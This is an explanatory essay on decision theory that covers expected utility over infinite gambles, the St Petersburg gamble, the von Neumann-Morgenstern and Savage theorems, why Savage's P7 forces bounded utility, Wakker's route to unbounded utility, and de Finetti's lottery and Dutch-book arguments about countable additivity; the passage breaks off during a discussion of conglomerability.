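# Countable additivity and expected utility over infinite gambles: should an agent extend its probability and utility framework or reconsider it?

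## What are infinite gambles, and why do they raise a question about an agent's framework?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what the outcome will be. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by its probability (a number for how likely it is), adds up the products, and chooses the option with the largest sum. This sum always exists when an option has finitely many possible outcomes, but when there are infinitely many, it may grow without limit or fail to settle on any value. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for three centuries about what an agent should do in those cases.

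### States, acts and utilities

A *state* is a complete way the world might be, an *event* is a set of states, and an *act* assigns an outcome to each state. There is a kitchen example in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A cook can add one more egg to an omelet, and the egg may be rotten. Adding it leads to a large omelet if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Leaving it out leads to a small omelet either way. Suppose the cook puts the probability of a fresh egg at 0.9, and has utilities of 10 for the large omelet, 6 for the small one and 0 for the ruined one. Then:

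- adding the egg: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- leaving it out: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6

So she should add the egg, as she should whenever the probability that it is fresh is above 0.6.

A *gamble* is an option in the form of a list: these outcomes, with these probabilities. Once the cook has settled on her probabilities, each of her acts amounts to a gamble. If a gamble has outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u is the utility function, its *expected utility* is

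p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The numbers 10, 6 and 0 are partly arbitrary. Multiply each by 5 and add 100, and the utilities become 150, 130 and 100. Adding the egg now has an expected utility of 145 and leaving it out 130, so the cook still adds it. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero point and in the size of a degree, and neither is more correct. Every such change preserves the ratios between differences. On both of the cook's scales, the step from the small omelet to the large one is two thirds of the step from the ruined omelet to the small one. That ratio has a meaning in terms of risk. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, explains that once the zero point is fixed, an outcome of utility 6 is twice as important as one of utility 3 in the sense that a quarter chance of the first contributes as much to a gamble as a half chance of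 the second.

A utility function is *bounded* if all its values lie between two fixed numbers, and *unbounded* otherwise. The size of the bound is arbitrary, because a change of scale can turn any bounded utility function into one whose values lie between 0 and 1. But no change of scale can make an unbounded function bounded, so whether a bound exists is a real feature of the agent's preferences. If the cook's utility has no upper bound, some outcome is so good that she would give up a guaranteed large omelet for a one-in-a-trillion chance of it (and a ruined omelet otherwise). There is a better outcome for which she would accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance, and so on without end.

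### Two strengths of additivity

*Finite additivity* is the rule that the probability of one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happening is the sum of their probabilities. *Countable additivity* extends this rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events.

The difference between finite and countable additivity matters when an agent knows only that someone has picked a positive whole number, and considers every number equally likely. Each number must then have probability zero, because any equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1 after finitely many numbers. Finite additivity allows this, but countable additivity rules it out because it would require infinitely many zeros to add up to 1.

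Many infinite cases have the same answer under finite and countable additivity. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands tails on each of its first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ. The probability that it never lands heads cannot exceed 1/2ⁿ for any n, so it is zero under either rule.

Countable additivity is standard in mathematics, but philosophers still dispute whether to require it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its usual axioms, regarded infinite probability spaces as idealised models of real random processes and, according to an older edition of the same entry, said he was limiting himself "arbitrarily" to the countably additive ones.

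### Where infinite gambles come from

An *infinite gamble* has infinitely many possible outcomes, each of finite utility. Ordinary situations can produce one. Suppose a repair succeeds on any given day with probability 1/10, independently of the days before. The wait is n days with probability (9/10)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/10, and there is no largest n. If each day of waiting reduces utility by one unit, the agent faces infinitely many outcomes, with utilities −1, −2, −3 and so on. The expected utility is still finite, at −10, because long waits become improbable much faster than they become bad. A gamble can also be infinite because its outcome varies continuously, as when utility depends on the exact moment a train arrives. Each exact moment then has probability zero, so expected utility is calculated with an integral instead of a sum.

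An agent rarely knows the maximum length of a real wait, even if there is one. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) calls questions with infinitely many possible answers "entirely normal". It points out that before someone looks out of a window, there is no finite list of everything that might be outside.

An unknown population size can be less well behaved than an unknown wait. Take a toy model in which the number of people who will live in the future is n billion with probability 6/(π²n²), or about 0.61/n². These probabilities add up to 1, and the chance of more than a million billion people is below one in a million. Now let utility be proportional to the number of people, as it is for a total utilitarian (someone who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare) if all the lives are equally happy. The expected utility, with a billion lives as the unit, is about

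0.61 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

and that series grows past every finite number, though very slowly. If utility rises only with the square root of the population, the same model has an expected utility of about 1.6. Both of these utility functions are unbounded. So unbounded utility does not by itself give a particular infinite gamble an infinite expectation; that depends on how fast the probabilities shrink compared with how fast the utilities grow.

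Infinite gambles differ from gambles on an outcome of infinite value, of which Pascal's wager is the classic example. If eternal life with God has infinite value, then any chance of it, however slim, outweighs every finite good. Goodsell shows that the difference lies in the order of "for every probability" and "there is an outcome". Utility is unbounded above when, for every positive probability, there is an outcome good enough that this probability of it outweighs a sure unit of utility. An outcome of infinite utility exists when there is an outcome good enough that, for every positive probability, this probability of it outweighs the sure unit. Utility can be unbounded above even if every outcome has finite utility.

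Infinite populations are also a separate subject, although the mathematics overlaps. Gambles, unending streams of benefit and infinite populations can all involve a divergent sum of infinitely many finite parts, and *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) proposes one technique for all three. But the parts of an infinite population all exist together, whereas exactly one outcome of an infinite gamble occurs, and that outcome is finite. A population of unknown size that is certain to be finite belongs with the gambles.

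### The St Petersburg gamble

The best-known infinite gamble with no finite expectation goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. His version used a die; Gabriel Cramér replaced it with a coin in 1728, and the name comes from the St Petersburg journal in which Daniel Bernoulli discussed the problem in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility. Each possible prize contributes its probability times its utility:

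1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Every term is 1, so the sum has no finite value.

Russell and Isaacs approach the full gamble through finite versions of it. If the gamble is cut off after n tosses, so that a player who has not seen heads by then gets nothing, its expected utility is exactly n. The full gamble pays at least as much as the cut-off one in every state, and more in some. So an agent who prefers options with that advantage must value the full gamble above n, for every n. A gamble cut off at a million tosses is worth more than a sure 999,999 units, even though the player has a three-in-four chance of receiving 4 units or less.

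Russell and Isaacs argue that the full St Petersburg gamble cannot be worth the same as any infinitely good outcome. Suppose an agent already has something better than every finite prize. If it trades that for the gamble, it is sure to end up with a finite prize and be worse off. The gamble is therefore worse than anything that is better than all its prizes. Since it is also better than each of its prizes, no outcome is equal to it in value.

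The early versions paid in money, and Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli answered them by arguing that extra money is worth less the more of it one has. If utility grows with the square root or the logarithm of the sum, the expected utility is finite. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this doesn't help in the modern version, because the prizes can grow fast enough to make up for the shrinking value of money. More generally, if an agent's utility has no upper bound, then for each n some outcome is worth at least 2ⁿ to it. A gamble that uses those outcomes as the prizes for the coin tosses again has infinite expected utility.

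The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought the offer was bogus because anyone who makes it is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. That is a fair objection to a casino's offer but a weaker reason to ignore the gamble. As Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson observed, the problem arises as long as an agent gives the offer some positive probability of being genuine. Suppose that probability is one in a trillion. The part of the gamble that ends within n tosses then contributes n trillionths of a unit to the agent's expected utility, which still exceeds any finite number once n is large enough. So an agent with unbounded utility can face the problem in an otherwise ordinary decision because of one remote possibility.

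### The extension that seems natural

The puzzle became a question about agent design in the discussion that followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a post about a stranger who offers to save an astronomical number of lives for five dollars. Yudkowsky, who writes on AI safety, worried about agents that protect themselves from such offers by assigning them extremely small probabilities. These agents would apparently have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after seeing huge amounts of evidence.

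One commenter asked why anyone should use probabilities and utilities here. An obvious justification is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but the commenter argued that the standard theorems either force utility to be bounded or cover only finite gambles. We might instead use probability and utility because they are the best framework we know, and make probability countably additive and use expected utility in all cases because that seems natural. In that case, the commenter added parenthetically, an AI capable of reconsidering whether this really is the best framework might eventually want to do so.

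If an agent justifies its framework with a theorem, it can respond to a bad result by going back to the axioms and asking which ones it is willing to give up. An agent that adopted its framework because it worked well in familiar cases has only that record to go on, so a bad result in an unfamiliar case counts directly against extending the framework that far.

That extension combines three separate decisions: whether probability is countably additive, which gambles expected utility ranks, and whether utility is bounded. An agent can, for instance, accept countable additivity and still use expected utility only for finite gambles. Goodsell distinguishes Simple Expected Utility Theory, which covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, from Expected Utility Theory, which also covers infinite gambles whose expectation exists. He calls the full theory a "natural strengthening" of the simple one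 but stays neutral on it, because it goes beyond the meaning of utility and beyond the idea that each possible outcome contributes independently to a gamble's value.

If all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and probability is countably additive, every gamble has an expected utility between 0 and 1. It is a further claim that the agent ought to prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility, so bounding utility doesn't settle which gambles the agent should rank this way. If utility is unbounded, the agent cannot rank every infinite gamble by a finite expected utility, since the St Petersburg gamble has none.

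The choice between finite and countable additivity affects even an agent with bounded utility. Suppose the earlier agent, which gives every positive whole number probability zero, faces a gamble in which the number n brings a prize of 2 − 1/n units. Every prize is worth at least 1 unit and less than 2. But each term in the sum of probability times utility is zero, so the sum is zero, which is less than the worst possible prize. With only finite additivity, then, the agent cannot define expected utility by extending the cook's formula to infinitely many terms, and it needs another definition of expectation.

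## What do the standard theorems prove about infinite gambles?

Most justifications of expected utility rest on one of two representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the older one in the 1940s, taking probabilities as given and deriving utilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both from preferences alone. The commenter was broadly right to object that such theorems either force utility to be bounded or cover only finite gambles, and the proofs show where each restriction comes from.

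### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The agent in this theorem ranks gambles whose probabilities it knows. A *mixture* of two gambles is a gamble in which chance decides which of the two the agent faces. The agent's ranking must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
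- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.

An agent's ranking of finite gambles satisfies these axioms exactly when it orders the gambles by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

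The proof measures utilities by the risks that the agent would accept. We can give the cook's ruined omelet a utility of 0 and her large omelet a utility of 10. If she is indifferent between a small omelet for certain and a 0.6 chance of the large one (with a ruined one otherwise), then the small omelet has a utility of 6. In a gamble with many outcomes, we can replace the outcomes one at a time, each with the mixture of large and ruined omelets that she considers equally good. By independence, no replacement changes how good the gamble is. At the end only large and ruined omelets remain, and she prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of a large one. That chance equals the original gamble's expected utility divided by 10.

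With infinitely many outcomes, some of the original outcomes remain after every replacement, and none of the four axioms governs what happens in the limit.

An agent can satisfy all four axioms without maximising expected utility over infinite gambles. Suppose it is indifferent between the outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. It scores each gamble by the limit of 2ⁿpₙ as n grows, where pₙ is the probability of xₙ, and prefers gambles with higher scores. Every finite gamble scores 0, because pₙ is zero from some point on. But a gamble that yields xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ scores 1, so the agent prefers this gamble to every outcome the gamble could have. The score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts, so the agent satisfies all four axioms over every gamble for which the limit exists. (Given the axiom of choice, the scores can be extended to all the other gambles too.) An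 expected utility maximiser that was indifferent between the outcomes would also be indifferent between all these gambles.

The claim that a rational agent also maximises expected utility over infinite gambles is therefore a further assumption. It is sometimes called the *extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis*, and it is easy to mistake for part of the theorem.

If utility is unbounded, the hypothesis even conflicts with the axioms, provided they apply to every infinite gamble. The St Petersburg gamble is better than getting 1 unit for sure, which is better than nothing. By continuity, a small enough chance of playing the gamble, and otherwise getting nothing, is worse than the sure unit. But any positive chance of playing it has infinite expected utility.

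### Savage's postulates and finite-valued acts

Savage wanted a foundation that did not assume probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) describes his theory as joining two earlier lines of work. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had derived probabilities from betting behaviour by assuming that money could stand in for utility, while von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken probabilities as given and derived utilities. Savage started with only the agent's ranking of acts. He assumed a *universal domain*, meaning that every set of states is an event and every assignment of outcomes to states is an act that the agent must rank.

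His postulates use the idea of a preference *given* an event. The agent prefers f to g given E if it would prefer f to g after changing both acts so that they agree outside E. A *null event* is one given which the agent is indifferent between all acts. In plain words, the first six postulates are:

- P1: The agent ranks every pair of acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- P2: A preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ.
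- P3: If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also does so given any non-null event.
- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on what the prize is.
- P5: The agent prefers some outcome to some other outcome.
- P6: If the agent prefers f to g, then for any outcome x there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events, each so small that changing f or g to x on any one of them does not overturn the preference.

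Pawitan and Lee illustrate P2, the *sure-thing principle*, with a race between horses A, B and C. Suppose someone prefers a bet that pays $100 if B wins to one that pays $100 if A wins. Then she should also prefer a bet that pays $100 if B or C wins to one that pays $100 if A or C wins. Both new bets pay the same if C wins, so that outcome gives her no reason to reverse her preference.

P6 is the most demanding of the six. It requires infinitely many states, and it rules out any outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. In *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, Molnar (2017) gives the example of someone who violates P6 because she would not bet her life against a penny at any odds.

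The postulates yield numerical probabilities because the agent's bets reveal which events it considers more likely. P6 ensures that the states can be divided into any number of equally likely events. Suppose there are 1,024, like the possible results of ten coin tosses. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on 700 of these events together, but would rather bet on 701 of them than on rain, its probability of rain lies between 700/1,024 and 701/1,024, or about 0.684. Finer divisions narrow this range to a single number. The resulting probabilities add up correctly for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, but the construction does not guarantee that they do for an infinite sequence.

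Savage could then obtain utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) states the result for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. If P6 holds, the agent satisfies P1 to P5 exactly when it ranks these acts by expected utility, with a finitely additive probability under which any event of probability p contains events of every probability between 0 and p. Abdellaoui and Wakker also prove a more general version that replaces P6 with two weaker conditions and allows the set of states to be finite in some cases. They leave out Savage's seventh postulate because it matters only for acts with infinitely many outcomes.

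### Why P7 forces utility to be bounded

Under P7, if an agent considers every outcome of act g in some event at least as good as act f, given that event, then it must also consider g itself at least as good as f, given that event. Likewise, if it considers every such outcome at most as good as f, it must consider g at most as good as f.

Without P7, an agent can handle finite-valued acts sensibly and infinite-valued ones bizarrely. Savage gave an example of this, and Wakker (1993) presents a variation in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*. A similar example uses the earlier agent that considers every positive whole number equally likely. All utilities are above 0 and at most 1. The agent values an act at its expected utility minus a penalty. The penalty is the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of the probability that the outcome's utility is below ε. A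 finite-valued act has a lowest utility, which is positive, so its penalty is zero.

Suppose an act pays 1 unit if the number n is even and 1/n units if it is odd. The odd numbers add nothing to its expected utility, because all but finitely many of them pay less than any given positive amount, so its expected utility is 1/2. The penalty is also 1/2, so the act scores 0. The agent would therefore rather have a thousandth of a unit for certain than this act, which gives an even chance of a whole unit. An act that pays 1/n for every n scores −1, so the agent ranks it below the even-or-odd act, even though it prefers getting any one of the prizes 1/n for certain to the even-or-odd act. These preferences violate P7, although the agent satisfies P1 to P6.

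Savage had not foreseen that P7, together with his other six postulates, implies bounded utility. Wakker recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered this. The proof, usually cited to Fishburn (1970), *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, assumes that utility has no upper bound and derives a contradiction. Savage added a footnote about the result to the second edition of his book in 1972.

1. *Build the act f.* Because events are finely divisible, there are mutually exclusive events E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Any states left over have a total probability of zero, so include them in E₂. Since utility is unbounded, there are outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each better than the one before, with the utility of xₙ at least 2ⁿ. Let f yield xₙ on Eₙ.

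2. *Show that f is better than every sure outcome.* For any n of 2 or more, let fₙ be the truncated act that agrees with f on E₁ to Eₙ and yields x₁ everywhere else. It has finitely many outcomes, so the agent ranks it by its expected utility, which is more than n. Where f and fₙ differ, every outcome of f is better than x₁. By P7, f is at least as good as x₁ given those states, and so by P2 it is at least as good as fₙ overall. Now take any sure outcome y. If n is larger than the utility of y, then fₙ is better than y, and so f is better than y too.

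3. *Improve f.* Let f′ be the same as f, except that it yields x₂ on E₁ instead of x₁. Since E₁ is not null and x₂ is better than x₁, f′ is strictly better than f.

4. *Apply P7 again.* Every outcome of f′ is one of the xₙ, and step 2 showed that f is better than each of them. So by P7, f′ is at most as good as f, which contradicts step 3.

If xₙ has a utility of exactly 2ⁿ, then f is the St Petersburg gamble, and f′ is the same gamble with a first prize of 4 units instead of 2. Whatever f′ pays out, the agent would prefer a new St Petersburg gamble to the prize. P7 therefore implies that the agent does not prefer f′ to f, even though f′ pays more with probability 1/2 and never pays less.

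A mirror-image argument, with outcomes that get worse and worse, shows that utility must also have a lower bound.

The proof uses only finite additivity, because the probability of everything after Eₙ is 1 minus the sum of n terms. An agent therefore cannot escape the conclusion by adopting countable additivity. Slightly weakening P7 would not help either. Molnar restates the theorem with a version of P7, taken from Fishburn, that applies only when the outcomes of one act are all strictly better or all strictly worse than the other act, and this version is enough for both uses of P7 above.

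Step 1 depends on two assumptions that Cassese (2023) identifies in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*. The first is that the states contain an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive, non-null events. The second is that every assignment of outcomes to states is an act, so the agent must rank f and f′ however strange they are. An agent that could reject either assumption would not face this contradiction.

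### How bounded utility fixes the value of infinite-valued acts

Bounded utility removes the conflict, and P7 can then extend expected utility to acts with infinitely many outcomes, as Savage intended. Suppose an act f has infinitely many outcomes, each between a worst outcome with utility 0 and a best outcome with utility 1. Wakker's proof bounds f above and below by two acts that each have finitely many outcomes.

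We divide the states into ten events by the utility of f's outcome: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. For the event where that utility is between 0.6 and 0.7, we construct a lower act that yields the best outcome on 60% of the event (by probability) and the worst outcome on the rest. Given the event, the lower act has an expected utility of 0.6, so every outcome of f there is at least as good as the lower act. By P7, f is therefore at least as good as the lower act given the event. By the same reasoning, an upper act that yields the best outcome on 70% of the event is at least as good as f.

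If the lower and upper acts are built this way on all ten events, f lies between them overall, and their expected utilities differ by 0.1. With a thousand events the difference would be 0.001, and the expected utility of f is the only number that lies between the expected utilities of every such pair.

The argument never adds up infinitely many probabilities, so it works under finite additivity. It also supplies the definition of expectation that was missing for the gamble in which the number n brings a prize of 2 − 1/n units. For any small amount ε, all but finitely many numbers bring a prize between 2 − ε and 2, and those numbers have a total probability of 1. So the expected utility is 2, not the 0 that came from adding up the products. (If some outcome is worth exactly 2 units, the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and playing a gamble that is sure to pay less, which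 is one reason why some people insist on countable additivity.)

Savage's full theorem, as Pawitan and Lee state it, is that an agent satisfies P1 to P7 if and only if it ranks all acts by expected utility, with a bounded utility function and a unique, finitely additive and finely divisible probability. Savage's postulates therefore justify using expected utility for infinite gambles when utility is bounded, but they do not justify countable additivity. Savage preferred not to assume it because, as Pawitan and Lee quote him, he knew "no argument leading to the requirement of countable additivity".

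If an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P6, its probability is countably additive exactly when they also satisfy a condition that Abdellaoui and Wakker call *set continuity*. Take a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, such that no state belongs to all of them. For each event, consider a bet that pays a good outcome if the event happens and a bad outcome otherwise. Set continuity means that any act better than the bad outcome is also better than the bet on some event far enough along the sequence.

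The agent that considers all whole numbers equally likely violates the condition. Let the events be "the number is above 1", "the number is above 2", and so on. No number belongs to all of them, but the agent gives each one probability 1, so it considers a bet on any of them as good as the prize itself.

Set continuity concerns probabilities and does not affect whether utility is bounded. Abdellaoui and Wakker note that it conflicts with Savage's own set-up, because he treated every set of states as an event, and his theorem then rules out countable additivity.

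### The same result when probabilities are known

A similar trade-off appears if we return to known probabilities and try to prove the extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis. The agent from earlier, which is indifferent between all outcomes but prefers one way of randomising over them, shows that we need a new axiom.

One candidate is a version of P7 for gambles: if every outcome of A is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as B, and likewise for "at most as good". This excludes the odd agent, because each outcome of its favourite gamble is no better than any other outcome, so the gamble cannot be better either. But if the agent must rank all infinite gambles, the argument with f and f′ still applies, so utility must be bounded.

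Another candidate is a stronger continuity axiom, under which if gambles L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on are all at least as good as y, and their probabilities approach those of a gamble L, then L is at least as good as y. This axiom implies that utility is bounded, even without any infinite gambles. Let z have a utility of 0 and y a utility of 1/2. If utility is unbounded above, let Lₙ give a 1/2ⁿ chance of an outcome with utility at least 2ⁿ, and z otherwise. Each Lₙ has an expected utility of at least 1, so it is better than y. But the probability of z approaches 1, so by the axiom z is at least as good as y, which contradicts y's higher utility.

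The stronger axiom makes the extended hypothesis a theorem, but only for agents with bounded utility. If probabilities are countably additive, a gamble with an infinite list of outcomes is the limit of finite gambles that keep the first n outcomes and replace the rest with some fixed outcome. As n grows, the total probability of the replaced outcomes goes to zero, and because utility is bounded, so does their contribution to expected utility.

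Wakker identifies work by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick in 1954 as perhaps one of the first extensions to gambles with an infinite list of outcomes. Their approach requires bounded utility. Utility is also bounded in a 1972 paper by Jean-Michel Grandmont, and Wakker traces this to the assumption that the agent can rank every countable mixture of the gambles it already ranks. Building a St Petersburg gamble requires such a mixture.

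### Wakker's route to unbounded utility

Wakker's theorem allows unbounded utility by dropping the assumption that the agent ranks every act. The agent ranks all finite-valued acts and any others that meet certain conditions. Its preferences over these acts satisfy adapted versions of Savage's postulates, including P6 and P7.

Two new conditions exclude the problematic acts. The first requires every act in the domain to be exactly as good as some finite-valued act. This excludes the St Petersburg gamble, which is better than every finite-valued act. The contradiction with f and f′ can't arise because neither act is in the domain.

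This condition might still allow some gambles with no well-defined expectation. Suppose the coin tosses determine a stake of 2ⁿ units as usual, and another fair toss determines whether the agent wins or loses it. Weighted by probability, the possible gains add up to plus infinity and the possible losses to minus infinity, so the gamble has no expected utility. But an agent might appeal to symmetry and judge it exactly as good as 0 units for certain.

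*Truncation-continuity* rules this out. To truncate an act from above, one picks an outcome as a ceiling and replaces everything better with it. Truncating from below replaces everything worse than a chosen floor. If an act is better than some finite-valued act, some version with a ceiling must still be better, and if it is worse than one, some version with a floor must still be worse. Suppose the agent considers the win-or-lose gamble as good as 0 units, and so better than a sure loss of 1 unit. Some version with a ceiling must then also be better than that loss. But every ceiling makes the gains finite and leaves the losses infinite, so every version with a ceiling is worse than any sure loss.

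Wakker proves that, under these conditions, the agent ranks every act in its domain by expected utility, and all the expected utilities are finite. The domain can include normal distributions over utility and any other distribution with a finite expectation. He also gives an example in which utility can be any real number, so the conditions don't require utility to be bounded.

Truncation-continuity excludes undefined expectations, and without it an agent could also disagree with expected utility about gambles whose expectation is finite. Cassese shows this by studying agents that respect a strong form of dominance, which he calls *coherence*. Roughly, if one weighted combination of acts has at least as much utility as another in every state, the agent must value it at least as highly. He proves that such an agent values an act at its expected utility plus an extra term, which he calls a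 "bubble". The bubble is zero whenever the act's utilities are bounded.

For example, suppose a gamble pays 1.5ⁿ units with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected utility is the sum of 0.75ⁿ over all n, which is 3. An agent can coherently value it at 4, adding one unit because its prizes grow without limit. But with any ceiling on the prizes, the gamble is worth less than 3. The agent would therefore prefer the full gamble to a sure 3.5 units but would not prefer any version with a ceiling, which truncation-continuity forbids.

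Wakker concludes that the main problem with Savage's axioms is completeness, the requirement to rank all acts. He cites Robert Aumann and David Schmeidler, who also considered completeness the most questionable assumption in decision theory. His theorem shows that an agent can have unbounded utility if it drops completeness and keeps the other axioms. But the proof that utility is bounded depends on both P7 and the act f, so we can't tell from the theorem alone which of them to reject. Someone who thinks a rational agent must be able to compare any two options will see the same result as a reason to accept a bound on utility.

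The conditions are also circular, as Wakker acknowledges. Whether an act belongs to the domain depends on how the agent ranks it, but the agent is only supposed to rank acts in the domain. Wakker sketches a way to build the domain in stages, so that each stage needs only the preferences the agent formed at earlier ones. The domain starts with finite-valued acts and then expands to acts whose outcomes all lie between two given outcomes. It next adds any act with a worst outcome but no best one, if some finite-valued act is better than all the finite-valued acts that the new act dominates. Finally, it adds acts that are unbounded in both directions, but only if their truncated versions have already qualified.

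Wakker's agent gives up any guidance about the remaining acts. Wakker leaves infinite and undefined expectations to future research and remarks that he knows of no "sensible" complete ordering of them. Even an ordinary act such as taking a job can be excluded, if the job carries a remote chance of a genuine St Petersburg gamble. No finite-valued act is then as good as taking the job, so the agent cannot use Wakker's theorem to compare it with staying at home.

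## Why require probability to be countably additive?

Savage's postulates establish only finite additivity, so anyone who wants countable additivity needs a separate argument for it. The usual test case is the agent described earlier, who considers every positive whole number equally likely. De Finetti described this agent's situation as a lottery with one ticket for each positive whole number, in which exactly one ticket wins. The agent gives each ticket probability 0 but is certain that one of them will win. Finite additivity allows these beliefs, so anyone arguing for countable additivity has to show that something is wrong with them.

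### De Finetti's lottery

In *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, Liu (2020) builds the lottery's probabilities from proportions. The proportion of numbers from 1 to n that are even approaches 1/2 as n grows, so an even ticket wins with probability 1/2. Likewise, the winning number is a multiple of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and belongs to any given finite set with probability 0.

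Some sets have no limiting proportion. For example, the share of numbers up to n that begin with the digit 1 swings between about 1/9 and 5/9 as n grows. Mathematicians can still extend the probabilities to every set of tickets without violating finite additivity, but the proof relies on a form of the axiom of choice and gives no way to calculate the added probabilities.

De Finetti's main reason for allowing such beliefs was symmetry. If an agent knows nothing that favours one ticket over another, he thought, a rule of consistency should not stop it from treating them alike. Countable additivity also requires some finite set of tickets to have at least 99% of the total probability, so the agent must be at least 99% sure that the winning number is no larger than some particular N, even if it has no evidence about where the number lies.

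One objection is that nobody could run this lottery. Liu cites Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who argue that any real process for selecting a number would favour those early in the sequence. He asks the reader to compare 1,729 with 2⁷⁷'²³²'⁹¹⁷ − 1, which has more than 23 million digits and was the largest known prime when he was writing. It is hard to imagine a process that was as likely to select the second number as the first before anyone had discovered it. This is a good reason to doubt that the lottery describes anything real, but requiring countable additivity implies something stronger, that an agent would be irrational to believe every number was equally likely to be selected.

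### Selling a bet on every ticket

Betting arguments do support finite additivity. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and an agent gives each probability 0.3 but gives "A or B" probability 0.5. It will pay 30 cents each for $1 bets on A and B, and will sell a $1 bet on "A or B" for 50 cents. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever happens. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. As Pawitan and Lee recount, Ramsey and de Finetti proved that an agent avoids every finite Dutch book exactly when its probabilities are finitely additive.

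De Finetti's lottery allows a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets. The agent sells a $1 bet on ticket 1 for 12.5 cents, a $1 bet on ticket 2 for 6.25 cents, and a $1 bet on each ticket n for 1/2ⁿ⁺² dollars. Each sale looks favorable to the agent because it gives each ticket probability 0 of winning. The agent collects 25 cents in all, but one of the tickets wins, so it pays out $1 and loses 75 cents.

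This can work even when every ticket has a positive probability. Liu presents a mixed lottery, a variant of an example that Ernest Adams published in 1962. A fair coin decides between de Finetti's lottery and an ordinary one in which ticket n wins with probability 1/2ⁿ. Ticket n then has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ overall. These probabilities add up to only 1/2, although some ticket is certain to win. An agent that sells a $1 bet on every ticket, each for slightly more than it considers fair, can collect little more than 50 cents in total and is certain to owe $1.

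The usual reply is that an agent can find each bet acceptable without finding all of them acceptable together. De Finetti held that a rational agent need only accept finitely many fair bets at a time. If the agent sells bets on only the first million tickets, it keeps the money and assigns probability 1 to never having to pay. If someone offers it all infinitely many bets as a single deal, it can see that the deal loses 75 cents in every state and turn it down. Its ranking of options is therefore consistent, and it violates only the principle that a package of infinitely many acceptable bets is itself acceptable.

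That principle also causes trouble for countably additive agents if the stakes can grow without limit. Suppose an agent bets $1 at even odds that a fair coin will land tails, then $2 on the next toss, then $4, and so on until the coin lands heads. Each bet is fair. But the coin will eventually land heads with probability 1, and if it first does so on toss n, the agent has won 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 dollars and then loses 2ⁿ⁻¹, so it ends up a dollar poorer.

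In 1999 Jon Williamson proposed a way to separate the two cases. According to Pawitan and Lee, he proved that coherent betting requires countable additivity if the bets involve only a finite amount of money. The doubling bets don't meet this condition, because no finite sum would cover them all. The bets on de Finetti's lottery do meet it, since only 25 cents and a dollar change hands. For this reason, Pawitan and Lee consider the dispute over additivity "not a serious issue". Betting arguments already assume small sums, so that money can stand in for utility.

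Williamson's condition answers the objection that infinite packages of bets are absurd because they need infinite money, but it doesn't explain why an agent should value such a package at the sum of the values of its parts. Someone who rejects countable additivity for probabilities has the same reason to reject it for prices. Liu adds that if we assume agents can draw every logical consequence of their beliefs, we can't consistently object that they cannot make infinitely many bets. He is right that the bets are no stranger than other idealisations in decision theory, but an agent that is able to make infinitely many bets can still refuse to make them.

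### Learning which ticket won

A second argument concerns learning from evidence. A *partition* is a set of mutually exclusive events, or cells, one of which must happen. A probability is *conglomerable* in a partition if the probability of any event lies within the range of its probabilities conditional on the cells. If an agent will be at least 80% sure of rain whichever cell it learns has happened, it should be at least 80% sure now. Countable additivity guarantees conglomerability in countable partitions, because the present probability is then a weighted average of the conditional ones.

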